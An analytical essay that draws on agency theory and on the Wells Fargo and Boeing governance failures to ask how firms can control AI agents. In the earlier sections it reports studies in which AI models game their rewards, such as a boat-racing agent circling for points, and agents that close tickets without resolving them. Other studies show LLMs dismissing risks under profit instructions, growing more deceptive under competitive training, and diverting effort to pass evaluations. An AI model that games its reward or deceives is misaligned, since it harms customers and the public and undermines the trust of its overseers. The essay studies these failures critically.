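# What Corporate Governance Failures Reveal About Controlling AI Agents in Markets

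## Firms, AI agents and the problem of delegation

Corporate governance is the set of laws and practices by which a company's owners, and behind them the public, try to control the people who run it. Shareholders cannot watch managers closely, managers cannot watch every branch, and much of company law developed in response to what people did when unsupervised. Firms now also delegate work to AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by taking actions such as setting prices, sending emails or placing orders. Most current agents run on a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text that can reason in words and follow written instructions. Controlling these agents is an old problem that economists and lawyers already have a vocabulary for, even though the usual reason for distrusting a hired manager, the wish to get rich at the owners' expense, seems not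 to apply to an agent that draws no salary and owns no shares.

### Principals, agents and contracts with gaps

Economists call the party that delegates a task the principal and the party that carries it out the agent. The agent may be a person, a firm or an AI system. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976), one of the most influential papers on the subject, defines the relationship as a contract under which one party engages another to perform a service and gives it some authority to make decisions. If both look after their own interests, the agent will not always do what is best for the principal. Jensen and Meckling define agency costs as the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on "bonding" (guarantees of good conduct, or of compensation for bad conduct), and the residual loss, which is the harm from any remaining divergence between the agent's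 decisions and the principal's interests.

Suppose a householder hires someone to carry boxes across a room. The householder can spend the afternoon watching, which is monitoring. The mover can leave a deposit against breakages, which is a form of bonding. The mover may still scratch the floor, having cared about it a little less than the householder did, and that damage is the residual loss. Eliminating this loss is rarely worthwhile, because supervising every step would take the householder about as much effort as carrying the boxes.

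Armour, Hansmann and Kraakman (2009), in *Agency Problems, Legal Strategies, and Enforcement*, trace the difficulty to the fact that the agent commonly knows more about the relevant facts than the principal, so it can skimp on the work or keep part of the proceeds. Complex tasks and wide discretion make this worse, but discretion also makes delegation worthwhile. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), AI agents involve the same trade-off, because the more an agent may do without approval, the less its principal spends on review and the more can go wrong.

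In theory, the problem could be removed by a "complete contingent contract", which specifies the agent's reward for every action in every possible state of the world. Nobody can write such a contract, for reasons that *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) lists. The parties fail to foresee some events and find it too expensive to think through and draft terms for others. Courts could not verify some of the relevant facts. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose, expecting to renegotiate or to let a judge fill it when more is known.

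Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the designer of an AI system is in much the same position. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by scoring its actions, the scoring rule (the "reward function") serves as the contract, and it has gaps for similar reasons. When OpenAI rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing video game, the system learned to circle the targets that gave points and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that such errors are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and that better engineering will not eliminate them.

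Suppose a vase stands in the path of the boxes, and the contract pays per box without mentioning vases. A human mover walks around it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will go straight through it. The human behaves better because human contracts contain implied terms as well as written ones: the householder could deduct the damage, word would get about, and the mover would probably feel ashamed. People can sign incomplete contracts because they know that courts, custom and conscience will fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI systems will need the same outside support. A fixed list of values would not be enough, since nobody would care about the vase if the boxes held medical equipment that trauma patients urgently needed. The system would have to predict what a community would judge wrongful in the circumstances, and weigh that judgment against the reward for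 moving boxes.

An LLM trained on a great deal of human writing can usually explain why one should not knock over vases, which the robots of 2018 were far from being able to do. Giving that knowledge weight in a decision is a separate ability, and it is harder to know whether an LLM will do so when a reward or an instruction conflicts with it.

Another remedy economists propose for incomplete contracts is to sell the firm to the agent when the outcome depends most on decisions by the agent that a contract can't specify. The agent then bears the full result of those decisions. For an AI system, this would mean a reward that reflects the broad returns of the business as well as the narrow task. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest, for example, that the reward for a photo-tagging system on a social network might also depend on advertising revenue, staff recruitment and bad publicity. This would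 broaden the system's goal to match the firm's, but it would not protect people whose losses never reach the firm's accounts.

### Disloyalty and external harm

An agent may depart from its principal's aim, or it may serve that aim faithfully and harm outsiders, and these two failures are easy to confuse. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) separate "direct alignment", in which an AI system pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, from "social alignment", in which its goals also take account of everyone else it affects. In their example, Mark builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network, and the model increases political polarisation. In one version, Mark is dismayed because he specified too narrow a goal and got a side effect he did not want. In the other, he learns of the polarisation and carries on. Because the software and the damage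 are the same in both versions and only Mark's wishes differ, a record of what the system did cannot by itself show which failure took place. An investigator also needs to know what the principal asked for, what the principal knew, and when.

An agent can depart from its principal's aim in mundane ways. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of an agent told to "resolve tickets quickly" that closes customers' complaints without resolving them. The agent has optimised a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the principal wants. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) describes personal AI agents that recommend more expensive options when the user appears rich, even when the user has asked them to ignore this.

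A principal who discovers this sort of thing has every reason to stop it, and one might hope that competition would help. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, works out how far it does. In the model each firm gives an AI agent computing capacity A. The agent diverts an amount b to an unauthorised task, such as passing an evaluation without solving the problem behind it, and chooses b to maximise

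m · Π(A − b) + f(b).

Here Π is the firm's profit from the capacity left for useful work, and f(b) is the score the agent gets from the diversion. The factor m = 1 − q + ρq is the share of profit the firm can expect to keep, where q is the probability of an economy-wide loss and ρ is the fraction of output that survives it. When agents divert more, firms want less labour, wages fall, and each remaining unit of useful AI work earns more, which gives agents more incentive to do it. But diversion also raises q, which lowers m without changing f and so weakens that incentive. Together, these effects can produce one stable outcome with little diversion and another with a lot.

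Market discipline is therefore only partial, even when the agent gives some weight to profit and its misconduct reduces profit. When the agent faithfully pursues profit in ways that harm others, the pull towards Π encourages the harm.

Such costs are external harm because they fall on people outside the relation between principal and agent, such as customers or the public. Company law addresses some of them. Armour and colleagues distinguish three conflicts: between owners and managers, between controlling and minority owners, and between the firm and those it deals with. In the third, the firm is the agent, and creditors, workers and customers are principals whom it may exploit or mislead. People who have no contract with the firm need other protection. Some losses to outsiders do not count as failures. Korinek and Balwit note that a company that wins customers from a rival imposes a cost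 that society has decided to allow.

### How an AI system acquires a profit goal

An AI system inherits a profit goal when it pursues the firm's profit because someone instructed, trained or selected it to. It amplifies the goal when it pursues profit further, faster or by worse means than the firm asked for or than its staff would have. Inheriting the goal is often harmless. A hotel that buys pricing software, for example, presumably wants it to make money. Showing amplification requires comparing the system's behavior with what the firm asked for or with what human staff would do, which experiments do not always do.

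The most direct way for a firm to influence an AI agent is through its instructions. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested eight LLMs as financial operations assistants at a fictional maker of cleaning products. Each model read a document containing an ambiguous warning, such as workplace incidents that rose from one to two to four over three quarters, alongside a reassuring note from the company's safety coordinator. Some prompts included an extra paragraph that named profitability as the primary objective and cautioned against both needless escalation and failure to surface material risks. In an experiment of 3,600 trials, that paragraph raised the share of answers that dismissed the risk by 6.8 percentage points and cut recommendations to alert the board from 74.4% to 60.5%. The effect did not depend on the word "profit", since an instruction to use "sound business judgment"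 shifted answers by 7.2 points in a follow-up with four models.

The models acknowledged the danger in more than 99% of their written reasoning, with or without the paragraph. But when it was included, they gave the danger less weight, using financial arguments against the warning in 36.1% of cases instead of 24.2%.

One could object that the models were only following orders, but So replies that an equally forceful instruction to put safety first did not change their behaviour, although it should have if they simply did what they were told. That reply is weaker than it looks, since models that already lean towards caution have little to change when told to be cautious.

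The better reason to call this amplification is that the prompt included a warning against missing material risks, so models that dismissed the risk went beyond what the firm had asked. The test included no human staff, so it does not show whether the models did worse than people would have under the same instruction.

The effect was very small in three of the eight models, from Alibaba, Google and Anthropic, and every model warned of unambiguous dangers, whatever its instructions. In a small preliminary test, the most susceptible model lost most of its bias when it reasoned for longer.

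Training can instil the goal without any such instruction. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) had two small open models write competing sales pitches for real products. Twenty simulated customers chose between the pitches, and training reinforced the winner and discarded the loser. The procedure did not reward lying as such. After one variant of the training, Meta's Llama model won about 56% of its contests against its untrained self, and the share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. Human readers also preferred the trained model's pitches, in 520 of 925 comparisons.

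El and Zou present this as a trade-off between competitive success and honesty, but their results are mixed. Under another variant, the misrepresentation rate of Alibaba's Qwen model rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, with almost no improvement in sales. In a parallel task with social media posts, Qwen's rate of disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, while Llama's fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. Training on what audiences like can introduce deception that nobody requested, but how much it introduces, and whether the deception helps the model compete, seems to depend on the model and the task.

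Market selection can favour behaviour that nobody instructed or trained an agent to produce. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, quote the economist Armen Alchian's 1950 observation that firms that make profits survive, whatever reasoning or motive produced the profits. The same could hold for AI agents. A firm that tries several sales agents and keeps the top earner selects for whatever made that agent earn, and may never learn what it was. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) compares training to the development of a single organism. It compares selection among models, as developers, consumers and regulators choose which to use, copy or ban, to the evolution of a species.

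Researchers have begun to build small versions of such processes. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), agents earn currency by answering arithmetic problems and go bankrupt when their balance drops below zero. A new agent replaces each bankrupt one, with a prompt altered from that of one of the five most profitable agents. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), six LLM agents revised their own strategies as they competed for bids across 50 scenarios. They drifted towards deception even where honest strategies remained viable, apparently because deceptive tactics carried over better from one task to the next. Agents revising their own strategies under competition is not quite the same as a market eliminating unprofitable agents. Of the three routes, selection has the thinnest evidence, and *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) treats how competition shapes which agents firms train and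 deploy as an open question for economists.

### Are corporations already misaligned optimisers?

Some writers argue that society has long experience of powerful artificial agents with the wrong goal, in the form of corporations. Kuipers (2012), a computer scientist, described corporations as artificial creatures that already take part in society as intelligent agents. In *The Alignment Problem Is Not New*, the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly (2023) compared them to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imagined AI system, whose only goal is to make paperclips and which ends up consuming everything, including people. "We have already created a race of paperclip maximizers", O'Reilly wrote, arguing that companies maximize profit instead of paperclips. His main example is Purdue Pharma, which lobbied to limit the risk warnings on its opioid OxyContin and marketed the drug as non-addictive.

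The most useful part of O'Reilly's argument is his explanation of why human control failed. Executives and directors are supposed to restrain the company, but stock options give them "the same reward function as the machine" they govern. He expects AI systems to inherit the objectives of the corporations that own them. A forum post, *My take on AI Alignment*, goes further and calls the failure to align corporations with the public good a "live demonstration" that people cannot solve alignment problems at all. A commenter pointed out that early chartered companies such as the British and Dutch East India Companies never aimed at the general good. They served investors and rulers faithfully, enriching them at the expense of colonial subjects.

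The fullest reply is Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment. It argues that corporations consist of humans, who might refuse a monstrous order, and that an executive may pass up a gain for the company out of fear of personal liability. A company also thinks no faster than its staff, is often worse at strategy than its smartest employee, and faces rivals and governments as intelligent as it is. A powerful AI system might run much faster, copy itself and improve itself. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* likewise calls corporations superintelligent only in a limited, collective sense. Decades earlier, Jensen and Meckling had objected to describing a firm as if it were a single mind. They wrote that the firm "is not an individual" and that its behaviour resembles that of a market, in that it results from many people's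 conflicting aims.

The critics are right that a corporation is a poor preview of a superintelligent machine. Jensen and Meckling's warning is also sound, although a process without intentions can still do harm, as it did to OxyContin's victims. But nearly all the internal restraints on Arbital's list depend on a company's staff. A firm that replaces salespeople with AI agents removes employees who might balk, who fear prosecution and who work at human speed. The reply to O'Reilly therefore loses some of its force as firms delegate more. Directors, competitors and regulators remain, and the three models that resisted So's profit instruction suggest that training can provide a partial substitute for a conscience. "Will inherit" is also stronger than the evidence allows. An AI system can inherit a profit goal, but how far it does so depends on what its makers and users do.

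### The tools of corporate law

Armour and colleagues sort the law's answers to agency problems into ten strategies, and add the means of enforcing them. In condensed form, with two doctrines that matter for AI agents, the main tools are these:

- Rules forbid or require specific acts in advance, as limits on dividends do to protect creditors.
- Standards, such as good faith, let a court judge conduct afterwards.
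- The duty of oversight obliges directors and officers to set up reporting systems and act on warnings.
- Disclosure duties oblige a firm to inform investors before they buy its shares.
- Exit rights let investors sell their shares or, after some mergers, claim their value in cash.
- Appointment rights let shareholders choose and remove directors.
- Decision rights reserve the largest steps, such as mergers, for shareholders' approval.
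- Rewards, such as stock options, tie the agent's income to the principal's.
- Trusteeship leaves a decision to someone with nothing to gain from it, such as an independent director, and relies on conscience, pride and reputation.
- Gatekeeper liability threatens auditors and lawyers with penalties if they let misconduct pass.
- Public enforcement and private lawsuits punish breaches after the fact.
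- Vicarious liability makes a principal answer for what its agent does within the assigned work.

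## Wells Fargo: sales targets that produced false accounts

For years, Wells Fargo, one of the largest banks in the United States, fired employees for opening accounts without customers' consent while its managers kept raising the sales targets those employees were trying to meet. The agents in this case were tellers, bankers and branch managers, so the failure did not require AI.

The main evidence comes from regulators and from the bank itself. In September 2016 the bank accepted orders from two federal regulators. One was the *Consent Order* of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), whose findings the bank neither admitted nor denied. Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report*, written for the bank's independent directors with the help of an outside law firm, followed in April 2017. In the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2020), the bank admitted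 that a statement of facts was true, and prosecutors promised not to bring charges if it kept to certain terms.

### A target for products per household

Wells Fargo told investors that cross-selling, which means selling more products to existing customers, was the "cornerstone" of its business model, and it regularly published the average number of products per household as proof of success. It also told them that it sold customers what they needed, but managers in the Community Bank, the division that ran the branches, set targets by volume. As a target, products per household was a proxy for satisfied and profitable customers. A family with its savings, mortgage and credit card at one bank is probably both, but a family can also hold six products because a banker opened three of them without being asked.

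Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the Community Bank from 2007, and her head of planning, Matthew Raphaelson, were responsible for the sales goals. According to the Wells Fargo report, managers called these goals "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to meet them. The goals passed from regions to branches and then to individual bankers. Managers at each level ranked their subordinates, and daily "Motivator" reports listed the rankings. A campaign called Jump into January raised daily targets at the start of each year, and bankers held back accounts in December to count them in January.

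The bonuses were small. In early 2012, a banker who averaged about nine qualifying sales a day could earn $250 a quarter, and one who averaged 13 could earn $800. The directors' lawyers reviewed 1,341 investigation files and found that staff who admitted misconduct often blamed sales pressure but seldom mentioned bonuses. The lawyers acknowledged that people who had just lost their jobs might well prefer that explanation, but other witnesses also described fearing bad reviews and dismissal.

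### How staff met the target

Employees forged signatures, ordered debit cards and invented PINs to activate them, and applied for credit cards in customers' names. Some sold duplicate accounts to customers who would never use them. Others opened accounts for their relatives. One branch manager had a teenage daughter with 24 accounts and a husband with 21.

The bank tried to measure the quality of new accounts as well as their number. It tracked the share that customers funded with more than a trivial sum, and it surveyed customers by telephone. Staff responded by moving customers' money from existing accounts into the new ones, a practice known as "simulated funding", and by replacing customers' phone numbers so that the survey could not reach them. The head of the Arizona region treated the minimum funding rate of 87.5% as a target, telling a district manager to work within it and mentioning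 the "opportunity costs of 100% funded accounts".

The usual figure of two million false accounts comes from the bank's own estimate, reported in the CFPB order, that 1,534,280 deposit accounts and 565,443 credit card applications may have lacked authorisation. The CFPB itself found hundreds of thousands of unauthorised deposit accounts and tens of thousands of unauthorised card applications. The bank's estimate covers only May 2011 to July 2015 and excludes debit cards. For 2002 to 2016, the Department of Justice puts the number of unauthorised or fraudulent accounts and products in the millions. Between 2011 and 2016, the bank referred more than 23,000 employees for investigation and dismissed over 5,300, almost all of them from branches.

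Direct charges to customers were modest, about $2.4 million in fees on the suspect accounts and cards. Customers also had their personal data misused and, in some cases, their credit ratings damaged.

The false accounts barely raised the published ratio of products per household. When consultants to the directors removed every unfunded account and every suspect deposit account and credit card, the ratio fell by at most 0.04, from around six. Products that customers had accepted but never used probably mattered more. The Community Bank's leaders recognised that up to a tenth of the products in the ratio had not been used for a year. Forgery was the criminal part of a much wider practice of selling products that customers did not want, and many of these accounts lost the bank money. Staff pursued the sales target without the profit goal behind it, and so harmed both the bank and people outside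 it.

### When a stronger bonus lowers value

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled a worker who has several tasks, of which the employer can measure only some. Suppose a banker puts effort s into selling, which the bank counts, and effort q into finding out what customers need, which it can't count. The bank pays a bonus b for each unit of selling. The banker chooses s and q to maximise

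b · s − C(s, q),

where C is the personal cost of the work. Holmström and Milgrom also include luck in the measured result and the worker's dislike of risk, which give further reasons for a weak bonus. Their main point needs neither. It needs the two tasks to compete, so that more effort on one makes effort on the other more costly.

A simple cost function with this property (the numbers are invented for illustration) is

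C = (s² + sq + q²)/3 − 4(s + q).

The term sq means that doing more of one task makes the other harder. The last term reflects some satisfaction in doing the job properly, so the banker does some of both tasks even for a fixed salary. Setting the derivatives of the banker's payoff to zero gives 2s + q = 12 + 3b and s + 2q = 12, so s = 4 + 2b and q = 4 − b. Let the bank's gain be s times q, since a sale is worth little if it doesn't suit the customer. Total value is that gain minus C. The bonus cancels out because it is a transfer from the bank to the banker.

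| Bonus b | Selling s | Finding needs q | Bank's gain sq | Total value sq − C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 32 |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 18 | 33 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 16 | 28 |
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 17 |
| 4 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A small bonus helps a little, but raising it from 1 to 3 increases selling by two thirds and cuts total value by almost half, even though the banker works harder. A manager who looks only at the second column will see steady improvement. Holmström and Milgrom conclude that when the unmeasured task matters enough, a fixed salary can be better than any bonus, even if the employer measures the other task perfectly.

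In the model, b stands for anything that makes the banker better off as the count rises. That includes keeping their job, which is worth far more than $250 a quarter, so the incentive at Wells Fargo was much stronger than the bonuses alone provided.

The model predicts neglect of customers, but it predicts forgery only if we add a third activity that raises the count without creating any value. A higher b rewards this activity too, and it becomes relatively attractive once honest sales are hard to find. The timing is consistent with this, since the Department of Justice dates the worst of the misconduct from 2010, when the sales plans moved further away from what customers would buy.

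False sales also raised later targets, because the bank usually calculated growth from the previous year's total without removing them. Suppose a branch reports 1,000 sales, of which 100 are false, and must grow by 5% the next year. If honest sales stay at 900, the branch needs to increase false sales by 50%, from 100 to 150, to reach its new target of 1,050.

Senior managers understood the danger in principle. In 2004 Tolstedt wrote to John Stumpf, later the chief executive, that a bank rewarding "sales per day alone" was "asking for trouble". In 2012 Raphaelson told a colleague that he kept in mind the investor Charlie Munger's saying that high goals increase the percentage of cheating.

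### Why years of dismissals changed so little

The bank's internal investigators had identified the cause by 2004. In a report that August, they projected 680 cases of sales "gaming" for the year, up from 63 in 2000, and wrote that staff felt unable to meet their goals honestly. They recommended reducing or dropping the goals, and noted that two other banks had seen far fewer dismissals for gaming after changing their incentive schemes. The Wells Fargo directors found no evidence that the report was sent beyond its first recipients, who included the chief auditor and a senior employment lawyer.

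In late 2013 Stumpf learned that the Community Bank was dismissing about 1% of its staff each year for such violations. He took this as good news because it meant that 99% were doing their jobs properly. Raphaelson called a similar figure "mind boggling" because it was so low. But the 1% was an annual rate and counted only people the bank had caught, so the share of staff who had cheated at some point was higher. It is also impossible to tell from a single percentage whether the problem is dishonest employees or a bad target. Comparisons over time are more useful, and the bank had the data to make them. The share of new accounts that customers funded fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, while quarterly allegations of misconduct rose from 288 in mid-2007 to 1,469 in late 2013. Better detection might explain some of the rise in allegations, but it is unlikely to explain the fall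 in funding.

Wells Fargo gave its divisions great independence, under the motto "run it like you own it". The Community Bank's risk officer, Claudia Russ Anderson, reported to Tolstedt and only secondarily to the corporate risk department. Wells Fargo's chief risk officer, Michael Loughlin, could not order a division to change anything. In 2012 the regional head for the West Coast told Loughlin that the sales goals were unrealistic, and Tolstedt instructed the regional head to stop talking to him.

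The other control units dealt with cases one at a time. Human resources held records on almost every case but never combined them. Lawyers mostly estimated the cost of lawsuits by dismissed staff. That cost was low, at less than $1 million in total settlements over a year and a half. Auditors rated the controls "Effective" because the bank was catching offenders and dismissing them, and they judged the bonus plans mainly from documents, without interviewing bankers. The bank's insurance did not cover employees with a known record of dishonesty, so in practice the bank had to dismiss them, and the dismissal closed the case.

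Employment lawyers recognised sales pressure as a root cause of the misconduct from about 2011, and staff on a human resources project recommended in 2012 that the bank stop raising its sales goals. They had no authority over Tolstedt and no reliable way to bypass her.

Outside pressure brought the matter to the board. The *Los Angeles Times* reported on the practices in 2013, and the city of Los Angeles sued in May 2015. The board's risk committee then asked how many people the bank had dismissed. A draft answer included the 1% figure, which was removed during a conference call. Emails suggest that Russ Anderson, with Tolstedt's support, had called it unreliable. The committee was told of 230 dismissals from one investigation, but the true totals, including resignations, were 1,229 in 2013 and 1,293 in 2014. Directors learned of the full 5,300 only from the September 2016 settlements.

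This account comes from the directors, and Tolstedt declined to be interviewed for it. Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, objected that the directors had largely ignored the board's central role. They do admit in the report that they should have centralised risk control earlier, demanded more detailed plans and pushed harder to replace Tolstedt. But Bloxham has a point. Papers for the audit committee had mentioned sales gaming since at least 2002, though management did not identify it to the committee as a noteworthy risk until April 2014. In February 2016, after several directors had lost confidence in Tolstedt, the board's pay committee still accepted Stumpf's request to treat her like her colleagues. The Department of Justice is harsher than the directors were on the Community Bank's leaders, who, according to its statement, knew that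 the goals were the root cause and gave the board misleading assurances.

### What the remedies changed

Wells Fargo's most direct remedy was to end product sales goals, which it did in October 2016. It tied branch bonuses to customer service and began automatically emailing customers whenever someone opened an account in their name. The email is a sensible check because it reaches the person with the most reason to complain, but it depends on a correct address, and staff had falsified addresses too. The bank also planned to move more than 5,000 risk employees from its divisions to the central risk department by the end of 2017.

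The board also canceled executives' unpaid awards (forfeiture) and recovered pay they had already received (clawback). Stumpf forfeited about $41 million and faced a clawback of about $28 million. Tolstedt forfeited shares and options worth about $66 million. With cuts for other leaders, the total passed $180 million. The board dismissed five Community Bank executives for cause.

These sums probably caught the attention of other bankers, but they came after the damage. The bank already had a procedure for cutting pay when risks materialised. In early 2015 the heads of risk and human resources used it to review the Community Bank and recommended no cuts, because they believed the problem was under control. A year later they proposed cutting some managers' incentive pay by 1% to 3%. Pay penalties depend on good information, and much of the information in this case came from the division under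 review.

The 2016 fines totaled $185 million. CFPB's *Wells Fargo Bank* (2016) lists $100 million for the CFPB, $35 million for the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (the regulator of national banks) and $50 million for Los Angeles. In 2020 the bank paid $3 billion more to settle with the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and admitted to creating false bank records and to identity theft. Shareholders bore these costs, although the bank had also misled them. According to Paul, Weiss' *Wells Fargo Reaches Resolutions with DOJ and SEC for $3 Billion*, $500 million of the settlement was to go to harmed investors.

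In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond $1.95 trillion in assets, a figure Schroeder and Anand reported for Reuters, until the bank had repaired its governance and risk management. A bank can treat a fine as a single expense, but a cap on assets costs more the longer it lasts. The bank cannot pay to end the cap, so managers who want growth must first satisfy the regulator.

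The Federal Reserve (2025) lifted the cap in June 2025, after seven years, once outside reviewers and its own staff had examined the bank's changes. The Federal Reserve (2026) ended the rest of the order in March 2026. Reg Report's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025) records that Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor and its former head of supervision, credited management, the board and "strict supervision". Barr was hardly a neutral judge of supervision, but the bank's record before 2016 gives little reason to think it would have done the same work unprompted. The cap did not stop the false accounts, because the bank had dropped its sales goals more than a year before the cap began. The cap also hurt people who had done nothing wrong, because it limited the deposits the bank could take and the loans it could make.

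### Which parts depend on human motives

Much of the pressure at Wells Fargo worked through fear of dismissal and shame at a low ranking, which an AI agent may not feel. Tolstedt's control over bad news and Stumpf's loyalty to her were human factors too. But most of the resistance also came from people. Regional managers argued against the goals, employees called the ethics line, and many left, with annual staff turnover in the Community Bank reaching 41% in 2012. A firm that gives the same target to AI agents may remove the fear but also lose the complaints and resignations that could have warned it.

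Other features of the case can arise wherever a reward rises with a count. If a false sale is easier than a real one and earns the same credit, any system that learns from the reward will tend to find the false sale, whether the reward counts accounts or minutes spent on a social network. Adding a quality measure gives the system one more number to satisfy, as staff did by simulating funding. If the system has contact with the people who do the measuring, it can interfere with the measurement, as staff did with the phone numbers. Basing each new target on the last inflated result makes the problem worse for software as well as for bankers.

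Selection can also favour cheating without anyone intending it. Wells Fargo promoted its best sellers and dismissed the cheats it caught, which favoured people who cheated without getting caught. A firm that keeps its highest-earning AI agents and discards those that fail an audit would favour undetected cheating in the same way.

Holmström and Milgrom's result may apply less well to AI agents. It depends on tasks competing for limited effort, and an AI agent with plenty of computing power might sell more and still check what each customer needs. Forgery does not depend on limited effort, and experiments would have to show whether AI agents resort to it under performance targets.

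## Boeing: a board that did not monitor safety

Wells Fargo's directors received late and diluted reports of sales misconduct, but Boeing's directors received no regular reports on aircraft safety at all. Two of Boeing's 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Shareholders sued the directors, and the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021) is now a leading decision on how a board must inform itself about dangers in the company's business.

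The judge, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn, was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so she had to take the shareholders' allegations as true. The case settled before trial. But the allegations were unusually well documented, because the shareholders had used their right under Delaware law to inspect company records and could cite the board's minutes and emails.

### New engines on an old design

In December 2010 Airbus announced a more fuel-efficient version of the A320, the main competitor to Boeing's 737. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft. When American Airlines, a loyal customer, prepared to order hundreds of Airbus planes in 2011, Boeing decided instead to put larger engines on the 737, which first flew in 1967. The board approved the plan that August.

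The new engines sat higher and further forward, which tended to pitch the nose up in some manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time. If that sensor failed, the software could force the nose down repeatedly while the pilots struggled to raise it.

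Airlines wanted pilots of older 737s to fly the MAX without expensive simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if that training was required. During development, Boeing made MCAS more powerful and extended it to lower speeds. It later admitted in a criminal case that two employees had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US air safety regulator, about this change. As a result, the FAA's report on pilot training and US airlines' pilot manuals left out MCAS.

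MCAS applied a fixed rule to a sensor reading and did not pursue profit. The commercial pressure was on the people who designed, described and sold it.

### What reached the directors

No board committee was responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee dealt with risk, but mainly financial risk. When directors discussed the MAX, they focused on cost, schedule and production rates. Management chose when to tell them about safety, and usually did so when the news was good. Boeing had safety procedures below board level, and some employees raised alarms. In June 2018 a senior manager at the factory near Seattle urged the head of the 737 programme to halt production because exhausted workers were making mistakes. No procedure required anyone to pass such a warning to the board.

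After the first crash, the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, assured directors that the plane was safe. In mid-November, newspapers reported that Boeing had not told pilots about MCAS. The board held its first call about the crash on 23 November, more than three weeks after it happened, and attendance was optional. In February 2019 the directors decided to postpone any internal investigation until the regulators had finished theirs. The second plane crashed on 10 March.

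The FAA had approved the MAX on the basis of incomplete information from Boeing, so a board that relied on the regulator was partly relying on its own staff. This weakens a defence the directors could offer, that the FAA had also let the plane keep flying.

Zurn, of the Delaware Court of Chancery, held that the shareholders had adequately alleged that the board never set up a system to monitor safety, and that it ignored the warning of the first crash and treated it mainly as a publicity and litigation problem. She also found grounds to infer that the directors knew they were falling short. David Calhoun, then the lead director, had told reporters that the board met very quickly after the first crash and considered grounding the plane. The shareholders alleged that both claims were false, and Zurn took such statements as a sign that the directors knew what they should have done.

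### How the duty of oversight developed

In 1963 the Delaware Supreme Court held in *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* that directors could trust their employees until something gave them cause for suspicion. *In re Caremark* (1996) changed this. Caremark was a health care company that paid about $250 million to settle claims over illegal payments to doctors for referring patients. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has an adequate information and reporting system. But he was approving a settlement under which the directors paid nothing, and he called a claim that directors had failed in this duty "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win.

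The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the duty in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), a case about a bank that had failed to report suspicious transactions. It set out two ways in which directors can become liable:

- They "utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system or controls".
- Having implemented such a system, they "consciously failed to monitor or oversee its operations", and so prevented themselves from learning of risks or problems that required their attention.

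Either way, the plaintiff must show that the directors knew they were not meeting their obligations. The court treated such a failure as a breach of loyalty. Delaware lets companies exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty or bad faith, so oversight claims survive the exemption, but plaintiffs must meet a demanding standard of proof. The shareholders in *Stone* lost because the bank had a reporting system, even though it had not worked.

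For years courts dismissed most of these claims. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell Creameries, whose ice cream carried listeria bacteria that killed three people. Chief Justice Leo Strine, writing for the Delaware Supreme Court, called food safety "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. Blue Bell's board had no food safety committee and no regular schedule for discussing food safety, and it had not heard about positive listeria tests that managers had received. Blue Bell replied that it followed food regulations and that inspectors visited its plants. Strine answered that this did not show that the directors themselves had tried to monitor safety.

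Zurn applied the same reasoning to a much larger and more complicated company, whose staff had safety procedures and whose regulator had approved the plane. After *Boeing*, a board cannot meet the duty by pointing to work that engineers and regulators do but don't report to the board.

*In re McDonald's* (2023) extended the duty to officers, the senior managers below the board. Shareholders accused the company's former head of human resources, David Fairhurst, of ignoring sexual harassment among staff. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held that officers must gather information about their own area and report serious warnings upwards. The suit still failed because Laster found that the directors had responded to the problem, which left them free to decide for the company whether to sue Fairhurst.

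### Directors may not break the law for profit

Delaware gives directors great freedom to take commercial risks, but they may not knowingly have the company break the law, however profitable that would be. Strine wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers" in *In re Massey Energy* (2011), a case that followed an explosion at a coal company's mine that killed 29 people.

Suppose an illegal practice brings in $50 million a year and the company expects to pay $10 million in fines. A director who approves it because it brings in more than the fines is disloyal, even though the shareholders gain. The rule limits the profit goal itself, which few parts of corporate law do. But it is hard to enforce because shareholders in these cases sue on the company's behalf to recover its losses, and a company that nobody catches may have none.

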